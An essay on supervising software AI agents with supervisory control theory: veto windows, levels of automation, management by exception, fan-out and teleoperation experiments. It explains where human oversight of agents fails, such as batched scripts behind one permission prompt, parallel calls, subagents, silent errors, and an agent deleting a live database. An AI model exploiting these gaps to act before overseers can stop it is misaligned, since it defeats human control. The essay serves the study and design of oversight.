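# Human Supervision of Software Agents That Act in Seconds: Veto Windows and Management by Exception

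## Supervisory control and the software agents it is now applied to

Supervisory control is an arrangement in which a person sets goals for a partly automatic machine, watches it work and steps in when needed. Engineers developed the idea in the 1960s and 1970s for remote manipulators, mechanical arms that an operator controls from a distance, often under the sea or in space. It later spread to aircraft, power stations and factories. The name comes from an analogy with an office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions, then report back in summary. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a person and a computer dividing work in the same way.

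People now supervise software in this way too. An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools, choosing its own next steps toward a goal. A person who asks it to fix a bug or clear out a mailbox usually has a stop button on the screen. The operator of an undersea arm could usually pause it, look and decide, but an agent can carry out many operations in a few seconds, some of them irreversible. Which parts of supervision depended on time that an agent's supervisor may not have?

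### Plan, teach, monitor, intervene, learn

Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who did much to shape the theory of supervisory control, divides the supervisor's job into five functions: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. An MIT manipulator, which Brooks and Sheridan described in *Superman* in the late 1970s, shows what each function involves. It had a computer between the operator and the arm, and an operator might use it to take a nut off a bolt.

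The operator first plans the job, which is to grip the nut, give it half a turn, tug, and try again if it holds. The operator then teaches the computer this plan by moving the arm to each position and pressing dedicated buttons, which builds up a short program. After each tug, the computer checks the force on the hand. If the force is above a set value, the nut must still be on the bolt, so the hand lets go, returns to its starting position and turns again. The operator monitors the program as it runs and can intervene by grabbing the control stick, which restores manual control, or by pressing a STOP button, which freezes all action until the operator signals what to do next. The operator learns from the trial run, edits whatever went wrong and saves the program once it works.

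The user of a coding agent performs the same five functions. A developer decides that the tests run too slowly and identifies which behavior must not change (plan). She writes the request and sets which commands the agent may run without asking (teach). She watches the log (monitor), interrupts the agent if it takes a wrong approach (intervene), and afterwards reads the changes and adds a line to the agent's standing instructions (learn). *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same correspondence. It places planning and teaching before the run and learning after it, which leaves monitoring and intervening as the functions the user must perform at the agent's speed.

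Sheridan and Hennessy attach rough time scales to the cycle. Feedback from learning to planning comes at long intervals, and feedback from intervening to fresh instructions comes at intermediate intervals. Feedback within monitoring comes at very short intervals, as the supervisor adjusts a setting and watches the effect. A supervisor who is too slow for the short loop can still use the long one to do better next time. That is a good way to improve a nut-removal program, but it works only if the damage from the first run was tolerable.

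Sheridan's shorter piece, *Automation*, lists six functions, adding diagnosing between monitoring and intervening. The addition suits agents because a user who notices that a log looks odd may not know what has gone wrong, and the agent normally keeps working while the user figures it out.

### Approval, veto and report

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, proposed ten levels of automation, running from a person who does everything to a computer that decides everything and ignores the person. Levels 5, 6 and 7 turn on when the person gets a say. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reprints the shortened wording that Sheridan published in 1992, which comes to this:

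- **Level 5:** the computer suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves.
- **Level 6:** the computer allows the person "a restricted time to veto", then acts.
- **Level 7:** the computer acts, then always informs the person.

In practice, the levels differ in what happens when the person does nothing. At level 5, the request waits and the action is delayed. At level 6, the action goes ahead. At level 7, the action has already happened, and the person can use the report only to repair any damage.

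Designers were removing people from fast decisions long before language models. Inagaki's example of level 6 is a combat aircraft system that warns the pilot to pull up when it predicts a collision with the ground, and takes over the controls if the pilot doesn't respond. The Aegis naval combat system has a mode that gives the operator more control than this, in which the weapon process runs automatically but the operator must press the fire button. It also has a mode that gives the operator less, in which the ship defends itself with no operator involved because the operator may be unable to finish the required actions in time.

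Designers have reasons besides raw speed to drop the approval step. In a simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and Inagaki of an emergency procedure at a nuclear plant, level 6 gave the shortest expected completion time and level 7 gave the best results for the operators' mental workload. Level 5, which requires approval, came first on neither measure. The operators were modeled rather than real, so the exact ranking deserves some caution. Inagaki treats the person as the final authority only up to level 5, so on that view the right of veto at level 6 already gives the person less authority.

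Neither the 1978 nor the 1992 version of the scale specifies how much time the human has at level 6, or how to work it out. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) returns to the 1978 table, where the computer informs the human "in plenty of time to stop it". By 1992, "plenty" had become "restricted". The change matters because half a second would qualify as level 6 under the newer wording, while the older wording excludes any warning that comes too late to use.

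Johnson and colleagues found two other gaps that matter for agents. The table's original title restricted it to a single elementary decision step, whereas an agent's task may take hundreds of steps. The table's building blocks also include requesting options, selecting, approving, starting and telling, but not stopping, which level 6 requires. Sheridan himself later said he was surprised by how seriously people had taken the levels.

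The *veto window* is the time between a person's first chance to learn of an action and the last moment anyone can stop or undo it. *Response time* is how long the person needs to notice the action, understand it, decide, and make a stop take effect. Sheridan and Hennessy mention an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming and presses "door open" as the doors close. The veto window is roughly the time the doors take to shut, and the response time is how long she needs to see the passenger and press the button. Almost everything about this case favors the human because she can see the problem directly, she has only one decision to make, and the button works at once.

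A system can also warn a person without leaving enough time for a veto. Inagaki (2016) lists an extra level, 6.5, at which the computer acts immediately after telling the person what it is going to do. An agent that prints "I'll now remove the old log files" and immediately removes them is probably at level 6.5, though its user may well believe it is at level 6, which allows time for a veto.

### Consent and exception

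Aviation researchers use simpler terms for the same choice. *Management by consent* means the machine acts only after a person approves, as at level 5. In *management by exception*, the machine acts unless a person objects, and people attend mainly to cases flagged as unusual. Levels 6 and 7 both fit this description, but the person objects before the action at level 6 and after it at level 7.

*Automation management strategies* surveyed 206 airline pilots and found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most often giving control as the reason. Their preference shifted toward management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical. The shift under time pressure is uncomfortable because a pilot who is short of time also has little time to object. The survey measured what pilots want, which need not match how well they perform. It also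 found that automation had surprised 78.2% of them at some point.

Management by exception is older than automation. Frederick Taylor, the engineer behind "scientific management", described an "exception principle" in *Shop Management* (1911). He thought a manager should receive only condensed reports that compare results with earlier ones. An assistant should go through these first and mark every departure from past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially bad. The manager would then have time to consider broad policy and judge the people under him. Taylor contrasted this with a manager swamped by letters and reports, who thinks he should initial every one and believes that this keeps him in touch with the business.

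A user who clicks "allow" forty times in an afternoon is in much the same position as Taylor's manager initialing papers. But Taylor's remedy, management by exception, relied on conditions that software may not meet. The reports covered every element of the management, and a human assistant checked them before the manager saw them. The exceptions were departures in results that had already come in, so the manager did not have to stop work in progress. With an agent, the exception may be an action already under way, and the agent itself or another program often has to flag it. A *silent error*, a mistake that sets off no alarm because every step appears to succeed, would never be flagged to the human supervisor.

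Software products often mix the two styles. The to-do list service Todoist lets users automate chores, and its *Add Human in the Loop to your automation* describes how the automation pauses before high-impact steps. If it finds three inactive projects, for example, it asks the user whether to archive them, delete them or do nothing. Routine steps run by exception, while bulk or irreversible ones need consent. Agents usually ask for consent through a *permission prompt*, a request that a person approve one tool call before it runs.

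### The agent loop and its missing pauses

A language model on its own only produces text. To make an agent, developers wrap it in a program that supplies the goal, a list of available tools and a record of everything so far. The model reasons about what to do next and writes a *tool call*, a request to run a command, change data or use an outside service. The program executes the call and adds the result to the record, which the model reads before writing its next call. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of a call. To fix a bug, an agent might read the failing test, search the code, edit a file, run the test, read the new error and edit again.

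In this plain form, there is a gap between one action and the next while the model writes its request. The gap may be short, but it lets a supervisor intervene, because the surrounding program can hold the request until a person approves it. Developers have good reasons to close the gap, mostly speed and cost, and several ways to do so.

Many models can issue several tool calls in a single turn, known as parallel calls, and the surrounding program may run them all at once. If an agent sends a change to each of five servers at the same time, a person who sees a problem in the first result is too late to stop the other four.

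A single tool call can also contain a small program, such as a loop that rewrites the address in every customer record, so ten thousand changes may get only one permission prompt. A *batch* is a set of operations sent together or in one script with no pause for review between them. The model usually doesn't monitor a script as it runs either, because it reads the output only when the surrounding program passes it back. Sheridan and Hennessy distinguish a computer that adjusts to feedback as it works (closed loop) from one that carries out detailed commands without any (open loop), and they warn that the supervisor may not know which she is dealing with. The MIT arm worked in a closed loop, testing the force after every tug. An agent's script may contain similar checks, or it may change all ten thousand records based on a wrong assumption about the first.

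An agent can also start subagents and give each one a piece of the task. Each subagent runs its own loop and returns a summary. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a similar hierarchy, in which one supervisor and one computer oversee many low-level controllers. They note that activity at other levels tends to be hidden from view. This is efficient in normal operation, but it makes the state of the system very hard to assess when something breaks. For the developer, this means that a stop command has to reach every subagent and that the log she sees may cover only the main agent.

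Technical shortcuts are only part of the explanation, because people often don't want the pauses. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dealing with dozens of items an hour. That is slow for software, and she could review each item. But they argue that doing so would return her to approving decisions one at a time, and she would lose the time she hoped to save.

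### What can be undone

Whether a missing pause matters depends largely on whether the agent's action can be undone or offset. An action is *reversible* if the supervisor can restore the earlier state, as with an edit to a file under version control, which keeps every saved version. An action can be *compensated for* if a further action can offset its effect without undoing it. If an agent charges a customer twice, for example, the company can refund the second payment, though the customer's account may have been overdrawn in the meantime. An *irreversible* action, such as deleting the only copy of a database, is one whose effects the supervisor has no way to undo.

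These grades depend more on the situation than on the command. A delete instruction is reversible only when a good backup exists, and an agent with broad access might delete the backup in the same script. The grades can also change over time. A wrong bank account number in a spreadsheet is easy to correct until somebody pays an invoice with it.

The veto window for a reversible action stays open after execution, sometimes for days, so a level 7 report may be all the supervisor needs. If the action is irreversible, the window closes when it takes effect, and the supervisor can prevent it only by withholding consent or vetoing it in time. Batches complicate this because one script can contain actions of every degree of reversibility. If a script edits forty files, issues a few refunds and then drops a database table that has no backup, a supervisor who wants to prevent permanent loss has to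 intervene before the script drops the table, even if she could easily restore the files.

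## Theory: how long a veto takes and how long it has

A veto works only if the person can complete it before the window closes. As a time budget:

veto window ≥ time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time for the stop to take effect

The right-hand side is the response time. Process engineers use almost the same list of steps for operators who answer alarms in chemical plants. *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time* (Akintoye and Harrow, 2016) calls this list "Detect-Understand-Decide-Act".

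Suppose a developer takes 4 seconds to notice an odd line in an agent's log, 10 to work out which customers it affects and 3 to decide. The stop command takes another 3 seconds to reach the program and halt the call, for a total of 20. If the call is a deletion that becomes final 15 seconds after the line appears, she is too late. A faster stop command wouldn't help, because she doesn't send it until second 17.

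A supervisor's response time also varies from one occasion to the next. If the window were exactly as long as her average response time, she would miss it about half the time. A designer therefore needs to make the window longer than that average, and it makes sense to ask how likely a veto is to succeed.

### Three chances to miss

For a person to avert a harm, a signal has to appear, the person has to notice it and see it as a reason to stop, and the response has to arrive in time. The overall chance is the product of three probabilities:

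P(harm averted) = P(signal appears) × P(person notices, given a signal) × P(response in time, given that the person notices)

If the three values were, for illustration, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, none would be very low, but their product would be 0.21, so the supervisor would avert about one harm in five. An unlimited window would raise the last value to 1 and the product to 0.42, so more than half the harms would still get through. A silent error sets the first value to zero, which makes the product zero whatever the other two values are.

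Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give a similar breakdown, without the arithmetic, in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They say that catching an AI system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them, and how well the available interventions work.

Safety engineers had already turned this into a requirement. After the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England, the Process Safety Leadership Group wrote *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*. The standards require a protection layer, meaning a safeguard that counts in a risk calculation, to have a means of detecting the hazard, working out what to do, and acting in time. A high-level alarm on a fuel tank is only part of a layer. Akintoye and Harrow recount that detection failed at Buncefield because of a faulty level sensor, so the alarm never reached the operator, and a separate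 safety switch then failed to shut off the flow.

The fuel-storage standards also give no credit to an alarm that relies on the part whose failure started the trouble, such as an alarm driven by a tank gauge that is stuck. Agents often break this rule. An agent that mistakes a live database for a test copy has no reason to ask before deleting it, so the same mistake causes the harm and prevents the warning. An average signal rate over all of an agent's errors may therefore overstate the rate for the most damaging errors.

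### Speed, parallel agents and batches

Three worked examples show where the time goes. The numbers are illustrations, chosen to be easy to follow.

If an agent performs 5 operations a second and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to respond, 150 operations go through before the stop takes effect. With eight agents working at that pace, 1,200 go through, assuming one stop command reaches all eight.

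How much this matters depends on the size of the job. A job of 10,000 operations takes about 33 minutes at this rate, so a supervisor who reacts to the first bad record still prevents 98.5% of the damage. A job of 100 operations finishes in 20 seconds, before she can stop it. Practice won't solve this, because even a 10-second response lets 50 operations through. To let only one through, she would have to respond in a fifth of a second, which is roughly how long people take to press a key when a light comes on, a task that requires no understanding or decision.

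**Parallel supervision.** Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, defined *fan-out* as an estimate of how many robots one person can effectively operate at once. It depends on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention. *Interaction time* (they prefer "interaction effort", since much of it is mental and hard to clock) is how long the person must then spend on it. Each robot takes up a share of the person's time equal to interaction ÷ (interaction + neglect). Fan-out is one divided by that share:

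fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose every agent needs a 20-second decision once every 120 seconds. It runs unattended for the other 100 seconds, so fan-out is 100 ÷ 20 + 1 = 6. Six agents at 20 seconds each fill the 120 seconds exactly.

That is a maximum, and a supervisor could reach it only if the agents asked for decisions in perfect rotation. If two agents raise exceptions at the same moment, each with a 30-second veto window, the supervisor settles one at 20 seconds and the other at 40, 10 seconds too late. If all six ask at once, the last waits 100 seconds before the supervisor looks at it.

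Switching between agents also takes time. If she needs 10 seconds to recall what an agent was doing, interaction time rises to 30 seconds and fan-out drops to 4.3, so she can supervise four agents. Olsen and Goodrich counted choosing the next robot and regaining context as part of interaction, and suspected that regaining context limited fan-out most. They also expected interaction effort to grow with the number of robots, so a measurement made with one agent would be too low for six.

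Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, first tried giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they ran before arriving or getting stuck. The times were consistently too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and set short goals when they didn't trust it.

Researchers track AI progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn that this is not how long an agent can safely run unattended. A model with a four-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a person four hours, so the horizon does not justify leaving it unattended for an afternoon.

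Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, put the missing delays into the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time includes both time in queues and time when a vehicle needs help but the operator hasn't realized it. In the simulation, 12 people each supervised four drones. The average wait was 35 seconds in a queue and 263.7 seconds for an operator to realize that something was wrong. Including these delays cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that supported the operator. The 36% drop came from the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The exact percentages are unreliable because only three people used each version. But unnoticed problems caused much longer waits than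 queues did, and shorter approval screens would do little to help operators notice problems sooner.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite earlier findings that performance drops significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. In the six-agent example, four agents keep the supervisor busy 67% of the time and five keep her busy 83% of the time, so a sensible limit is probably four, before counting any switching.

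When one approval covers a batch of operations, the reviewer's time is divided among them. If a reviewer spends 20 seconds approving a script of 40 operations, each operation gets an average of half a second. If the approval covers 10,000 customer records, each record gets an average of 2 milliseconds.

The average overstates the problem when every operation follows the same rule, because the reviewer can read the rule once and check a few unusual records. It is a fairer measure for a mixed script, where one line drops a table and the other 39 make harmless edits. Spending 20 seconds on each line would take over 13 minutes. The reviewer can take that long, since the script doesn't start until she approves it, but she may not think a routine script is worth the time.

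### How many minutes industry requires

To decide whether a person's response is quick enough to count as a safeguard, chemical and nuclear engineers start from the *process safety time*. The standard BS EN 61511 defines this as the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety function does not act.

Akintoye and Harrow make a first estimate of the time an operator has to act by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the equipment's limit by the rate of change. In their plant, a compressor alarm sounded at 80°C and the design limit was 120°C. If the temperature rose by 4°C a minute (an invented rate), the operator would have 10 minutes.

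They then checked such estimates by simulating a plant that makes para-xylene, a raw material for plastics. The simulation covered an overheating compressor, rising pressure in a column and a falling liquid level. All three scenarios left operators well under the 20 to 30 minutes that the alarm guideline EEMUA 191 recommends as a minimum for a safety alarm. The engineers concluded from the shortage of time alone that none of the alarms was effective as a protection layer.

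The nuclear industry has similar rules. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at the UK's nuclear regulator, sets out the British rule alongside those of the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) gives shorter minimum times for chemical plants, based on a consultant's practice.

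| Source of the rule | Minimum time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| ONR | About 30 minutes | No reliance on operator action, counted from when the operator is told |
| WENRA | 30 minutes | No need for an operator to start safety systems, counted from the initiating event |
| IAEA | 30 or 60 minutes (example values) | Actions in the control room, or out in the plant |
| EEMUA 191 | 20 to 30 minutes | Response to an alarm that counts as a protection layer |
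| Bridges | More than 5 or 10 minutes | Troubleshooting from the control room, or out in the plant |

Bridges adds that the allowed response time should be at most half the process safety time, which leaves a margin that the inequality alone does not include. A control-room response therefore requires a process that stays safe for more than 10 minutes.

ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle based on the view that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. The figure was not derived by timing operators. For faults that develop faster, ONR expects safety systems to start automatically. Where a design relies on a person, its owners must show that the operators will finish acting before the last moment at which the safety system can still bring the plant to a safe state. This requirement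 is the veto inequality with the plant's reaction time added.

Even with enough time, a person is an imperfect safeguard. Bridges wants operators to practice until the chance of failing to act in time is below 0.1, which may take one drill per operator per alarm per year. Under the fuel-storage standards, an alarm delivered through the ordinary control system can reduce risk by at most a factor of 10. HSL (2016), the laboratory of Britain's workplace safety regulator, does not count an operator with other demands on their time as an independent layer of protection. By that rule, someone supervising six agents at once would not count as an independent layer for any of them.

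The 30-minute figure would be too strict if applied directly to software. A reactor operator may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault from dozens of indications, whereas an agent's user may only have to press stop. ONR allows for simpler cases, such as a crane driver's. The driver is already in control of the load, the possible faults are few and clear, and the right action is always to stop the crane, so a safety case can credit a much quicker response.

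A developer watching a single agent send the same email over and over is in much the same position as the crane driver. Most supervision of agents is less like the crane driver's, because many different faults are possible, the user may be reading something else, and stopping isn't always safe. A user who halts an agent halfway through moving customer records may leave some records in both systems and some in neither.

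In *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, Goodrich and Boer (2003) reserve management by exception for automation whose limits the operator can easily detect and respond to, such as cruise control in a car. Where the limits are hard to see, they recommend management by consent, in which the machine makes its limits clear and the person agrees to a restricted task. An agent that runs a familiar set of tests may meet the condition for management by exception, but the same agent probably does not if it has access to a company's production systems.

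### Are agents too fast?

Many agents spend most of a task doing nothing irreversible, so the worked example of 5 operations a second overstates their speed. A model may reason for seconds or minutes before each tool call. An agent that reads files for 20 minutes and then deletes a folder takes its first irreversible action only after those 20 minutes.

The veto window, however, opens only when the person can learn of the action, so even a long task can leave too little time for a veto. If the agent decides on the deletion in the twentieth minute and the call takes 2 seconds, the window is 2 seconds long. Even a deletion that takes 9 seconds, as one agent's reportedly did, would be over before the developer, who needs 20 seconds to respond, could stop it.

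Reasoning time can widen the window if it shows the supervisor what the model plans to do. If the log displays a plan to drop a table 40 seconds before the call, the same developer has twice the time she needs. But the plan has to be visible, specific and settled. A model's reasoning about how to free disk space may include deleting old logs, compressing images and dropping a table, and settle on one only in the last line. A supervisor who objected to every option in the reasoning would interrupt constantly.

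A permission prompt just before the agent commits an action removes the time limit, but the supervisor still has to see what is wrong with that particular call, and the prompt may look the same for a harmless call. Zhu and Cai give a related warning against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

Slow reasoning can even make supervision worse. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, and by their formula a longer neglect time means a higher fan-out. Because an agent needs nothing for 100 seconds, its supervisor is tempted to take on five more. She may well be reading a request from one of those when the first agent reaches its irreversible step.

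## Experiments with delayed remote manipulators

The engineers who first studied supervisory control worked with delayed signals, and the person was often the fastest part of the system. An operator on Earth who moves a mechanical arm on the Moon sees the result an average of 2.6 seconds later. For an arm on Mars, the wait is at least 188 seconds. Experiments at MIT in the 1960s showed that people could control a remote manipulator despite such delays, which some engineers had supposed was impossible, as long as they kept stopping to look. The theory's assumption that an operator has time to pause comes from this habit, which worked because very little happened while she waited.

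### Move and wait

Sheridan and Ferrell (1963), in *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, measured how a delay changed how long people took to do one simple task. In some circumstances, they could predict the time with a delay from measurements that were independent of the delay. Ferrell, whose doctoral thesis Sheridan supervised, then extended the work to more complex tasks, using a "minimal manipulator" that could only move in two dimensions and grasp.

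Ferrell (1965) reported in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* that most operators found the same strategy on their own. They made a movement, stopped, waited for the picture to catch up, and only then chose the next movement. Ferrell called this "move and wait".

People settle on stopping and waiting because they overshoot when they steer continuously by the delayed picture. If an operator keeps the hand moving toward a block until the screen shows it arriving, the real hand has by then traveled for another 2.6 seconds and passed the block. If she reverses it and relies on the screen again, she overshoots the other way. Once she stops and waits, the screen shows the hand's actual position again.

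Accuracy stayed high, but every wait cost time. A rough version of Ferrell's prediction is:

time with delay ≈ time without delay + number of waits × delay

A job that takes 5 seconds when done directly and needs ten waits would take 31 seconds on the Moon and about 31 minutes on Mars. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose linearly with the logarithm of the distance moved divided by the permitted error, so each halving of the permitted error adds about the same number of waits.

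Approving an agent's tool calls one at a time slows a task in much the same way. If the agent needs 10 minutes for a task and the user spends 15 seconds on each of 40 permission prompts, the task takes 20 minutes. But the manipulator operator could see during each wait what her last movement had done, whereas a permission prompt mainly shows the agent's proposed next action.

### Replication with a six-degree-of-freedom arm

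Ferrell's manipulator was so simple that his results might not have applied to real equipment. In *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, Black (1970) repeated the test at MIT with a conventional master-slave arm, which copies the movements of the operator's arm and hand. It had six degrees of freedom, so it could move and turn in every direction.

Black created the delay with two video recorders. One recorded the camera's picture, and the tape then ran 26.25 inches to the other's playback head at 7.5 inches per second, so the operator saw everything 3.5 seconds late. White noise in the headphones kept the operator from hearing the motors and falling objects. Three students practiced for four and a half hours each, then stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another, and fitted a plate with a hole in it over a peg. Each task had an easy version and a more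 exacting one. Each student did every version ten times with the delay and ten times without it, for a total of 360 trials.

All three students moved and waited without being told to. The tasks took about ten times as long with the delay, though this ratio depends on the delay's length. Completion time again increased linearly with the number of waits.

The delay slowed precise positioning most. Black split each trial into getting the object, transporting it and positioning it. With the delay, positioning took a larger share of the total time and transport a smaller one, because the students could make big movements without much care. In the plate task, reducing the clearance from half an inch to an eighth of an inch made no clear difference to positioning time when the picture was live, but increased it significantly with the delay. With a live picture, the students had judged depth on the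 flat screen by moving the object back and forth until it looked right, and they couldn't do that when they had to wait 3.5 seconds for each look.

Three students are a small sample, though the pattern matches Ferrell's. A bigger limitation is that the times come only from successful trials. If a student upset the objects so badly that the task changed, Black ended the trial and ran it again later. The results show how slow careful people become under delay, but not the consequences of mistakes.

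### Sending goals instead of movements

Nobody can shorten the signal delay to Mars, so the way to save time is to wait less often. In "Supervisory control of remote manipulation" (IEEE Spectrum, 1967), Ferrell and Sheridan proposed doing this by putting a computer next to the arm. The operator would send it a subgoal, such as moving a block to a new position, and the computer would read the sensors and correct the arm until the subgoal was reached. The fast loop between sensing and moving would run entirely at the remote site, and only goals and reports would travel between there and the operator. A second computer, on the operator's side, could predict how the arm would respond. Ferrell and Sheridan thought a report of "OK" might be enough after a successful maneuver.

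Their laboratory had already built parts of this. The basic command in Mantran, a programming language for the arm, moved the arm in a given direction until it had gone a set distance or chosen touch sensors fired. The operator could therefore write a stopping condition into each command in advance.

The computer still needed a person to break the task into steps. In Ferrell and Sheridan's example, jaws must move block A past block B on a ten-by-ten grid. A computer that considers every arrangement of the jaws and both blocks must search 2 million states. If the supervisor tells it to move B out of the way and then move A, it does two searches of 20,000 states each.

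The planning method also accounted for irreversible actions. It treated each arrangement as a point on a graph and each action as a line with a penalty. Some pushes can't be reversed, so their lines ran one way, and the planner could give a risky push a higher penalty than carrying the block. An agent could plan like this too, but someone would first have to work out which of its actions can't be reversed.

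In *A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation*, McCandlish (1967) gave people a simulated manipulator with automatic routines for picking up a block, finding a hole and setting the block down. The routines eased the strain on operators more than they saved time. Operators still tended to want the picture while a routine was running, to reassure themselves that it was doing what they had intended. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, they did this often when a routine had bugs and they couldn't fully rely on it.

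### Why it was safe to wait

Operators in Black's experiment could generally pause without harm because the arm stopped when their hands did. But their hands drifted during the 3.5-second waits, and breathing alone could move the arm enough to spoil a fine alignment, so Black recommended adding a brake. An agent that needs approval for every tool call also stops when its user stops giving approvals.

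An agent with standing permission to act is more like McCandlish's simulated fingers. A knob set their speed, so they kept moving until the operator turned it back to zero. The user of such an agent also has to act to stop it. Brooks and Sheridan considered a similar problem with underwater vehicles that might lose contact with their operators. They wanted a vehicle to be able to continue the task, stop or surface by itself. A user who looks away for ten minutes is out of contact in much the same sense, and somebody has to decide beforehand what the agent should do in the meantime.

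The blocks and pegs also mostly stayed still, so once the arm had stopped, a picture 3.5 seconds old was as good as a live one. In *An Investigation of the Effects of the Time Lag* (Adams, 1961), people followed a moving target instead. The fastest part of its motion went through 16 cycles a minute, or one every 3.75 seconds. With the Moon's delay of 2.6 seconds, the target would be more than two-thirds of the way through that cycle before the operator saw it begin. Waiting doesn't help here, because the target keeps moving while the operator waits.

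A developer's private copy of the code does not change while she reads a prompt, but other people and other agents may be changing a shared mailbox or a live customer database. If a supervisor spends five minutes deciding whether to approve a refund, a colleague may have already issued it.

Black's students each controlled one arm and worked behind black curtains that kept out distractions. Ferrell and Sheridan expected some operators to have other demands on their attention and listed this among the reasons for supervisory control. Some twenty years later, Sheridan wrote in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that one command station could supervise many remote robots, but he noted that people in simple tracking experiments found it very difficult to control several independent tasks at once. The delay experiments can't settle whether one person can supervise several robots at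 once, because nobody in them used the waits to run a second arm. The students were in the position of a user with a single agent, not of one who checks on five others during each wait.

The operators could also usually see their errors, such as a peg standing next to the hole it had missed. McCandlish's program printed an error message if the fingers crushed the block or hit the ground. Some errors were harder to notice. Black's arm gave no sense of force, so students sometimes pressed the jaws against the table so hard that the arm could move only upward, and they might move and wait several times before they corrected the problem.

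A supervisor can see an agent's failed test as easily as a misplaced peg, but a report of "OK" after a silent error would mislead them.

When something went wrong in these experiments, the researchers could start again. Black set up the objects for another trial, and McCandlish's program reset itself. An agent's user can start again only if the agent's actions were reversible.

### Fast reactions and the remote computer

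Sheridan credits the 1967 work with showing that supervisory control had advantages even without a delay. A remote arm might have to react faster than a distant operator could, to avoid hitting something or dropping what it held. By his account, the theory already assigned fast reactions to the machine and did not assume that events would unfold slowly, although the amount of waiting in its early experiments could suggest otherwise.

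In the IEEE Spectrum article, Ferrell and Sheridan argue mainly from delay, and they thought direct control would be quickest when the delay was short. Sheridan's later description fits the equipment better than it fits their argument. The operator could set the hand to stop when it touched something, and the remote computer then reacted at its own speed, without waiting for a message to travel to Earth and back. Later experiments also support him. Brooks and Sheridan concluded that supervisory control could improve performance even with no delay, compared with every form of manual control except a master-slave arm with force feedback.

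The theory did not rely on a person on Earth to catch a block falling on the Moon, so the charge is wrong as it stands. A narrower criticism is harder to answer. The machine reacted quickly only to things that a sensor could measure and an operator could specify in advance, such as contact or distance traveled. A touch sensor detects contact even if the computer's representation of the task is wrong. The operator still had to judge whether the arm was holding the right block, and she had time to do so because the arm would wait.

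For a software agent, a question of judgment, such as whether a database is live or a test copy, can be as urgent as a collision is for a manipulator. Developers can replace some of these judgments with simple automatic checks, much like a touch sensor. For example, a rule could halt any script about to delete more than 100 records, whatever the records are for, but it would let through a script that deletes 99 of the wrong ones.

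## Predictive displays and the preview of agent actions

Ferrell and Sheridan's 1967 proposal included a computer on the operator's side to predict how the arm would respond. By 1984, Noyes and Sheridan had built one. A *predictive display* shows the operator the expected result of a command before she can see the real one. The delay stays the same, but she no longer has to stop after every movement to find out where the arm is.

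Users of agents also get previews, such as a written plan or a list of the files a script would delete. How much they can trust a preview depends on what produces it and whether anything changes before the agent acts.

### How the display works

Sheridan (1984), in *Review of Teleoperator Research*, describes a line drawing of the arm on top of the delayed video. With the Moon's round-trip delay of 2.6 seconds, a single movement goes like this:

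1. The operator moves the joystick. The signal sets off toward the arm and also drives a computer model of the arm on her side.
2. The model responds at once, and the drawing moves to where the arm is going to be. The video still shows the arm in its old position.
3. After 1.3 seconds, the signal reaches the real arm, which makes the same movement.
4. After another 1.3 seconds, the video of that movement arrives, and the arm on the screen moves into line with the drawing.

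If the operator keeps still for one full round trip of the signal, the drawing of the arm's predicted position should line up with the delayed picture, so each pause also tests the model. If the arm in the picture stops short of the drawing, either the model is inaccurate or the arm has hit something.

The display saves time by reducing the number of waits. If it cut them from ten to three, the 5-second job that took 31 seconds on the Moon would take about 13.

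The display doesn't give the operator a veto, though. If the drawing runs into a wall, the command that moved it there is already on its way to the arm, and a stop command sent half a second later will arrive half a second after the collision.

Sheridan describes a separate tool, a planning simulator, for trying out commands first. The operator sends commands only to the model, repeats them until she is satisfied, and then commits them to the real machine. He thought the predictive display suited only direct control and that supervisory control didn't need it. An agent's preview is closer to the planning simulator, because the person reads it before anything has happened.

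### How much time it saved

In a 1984 summary, Sheridan reported that predictive displays cut completion times by 50 to 150 percent on a variety of tasks with delays of 1 to 3 seconds. The upper figure can't be literally true, since a completion time can't fall by more than 100 percent. He may have divided the time saved by the shorter time, in which case a drop from 25 seconds to 10 would count as 150 percent, though it is a reduction of 60 percent.

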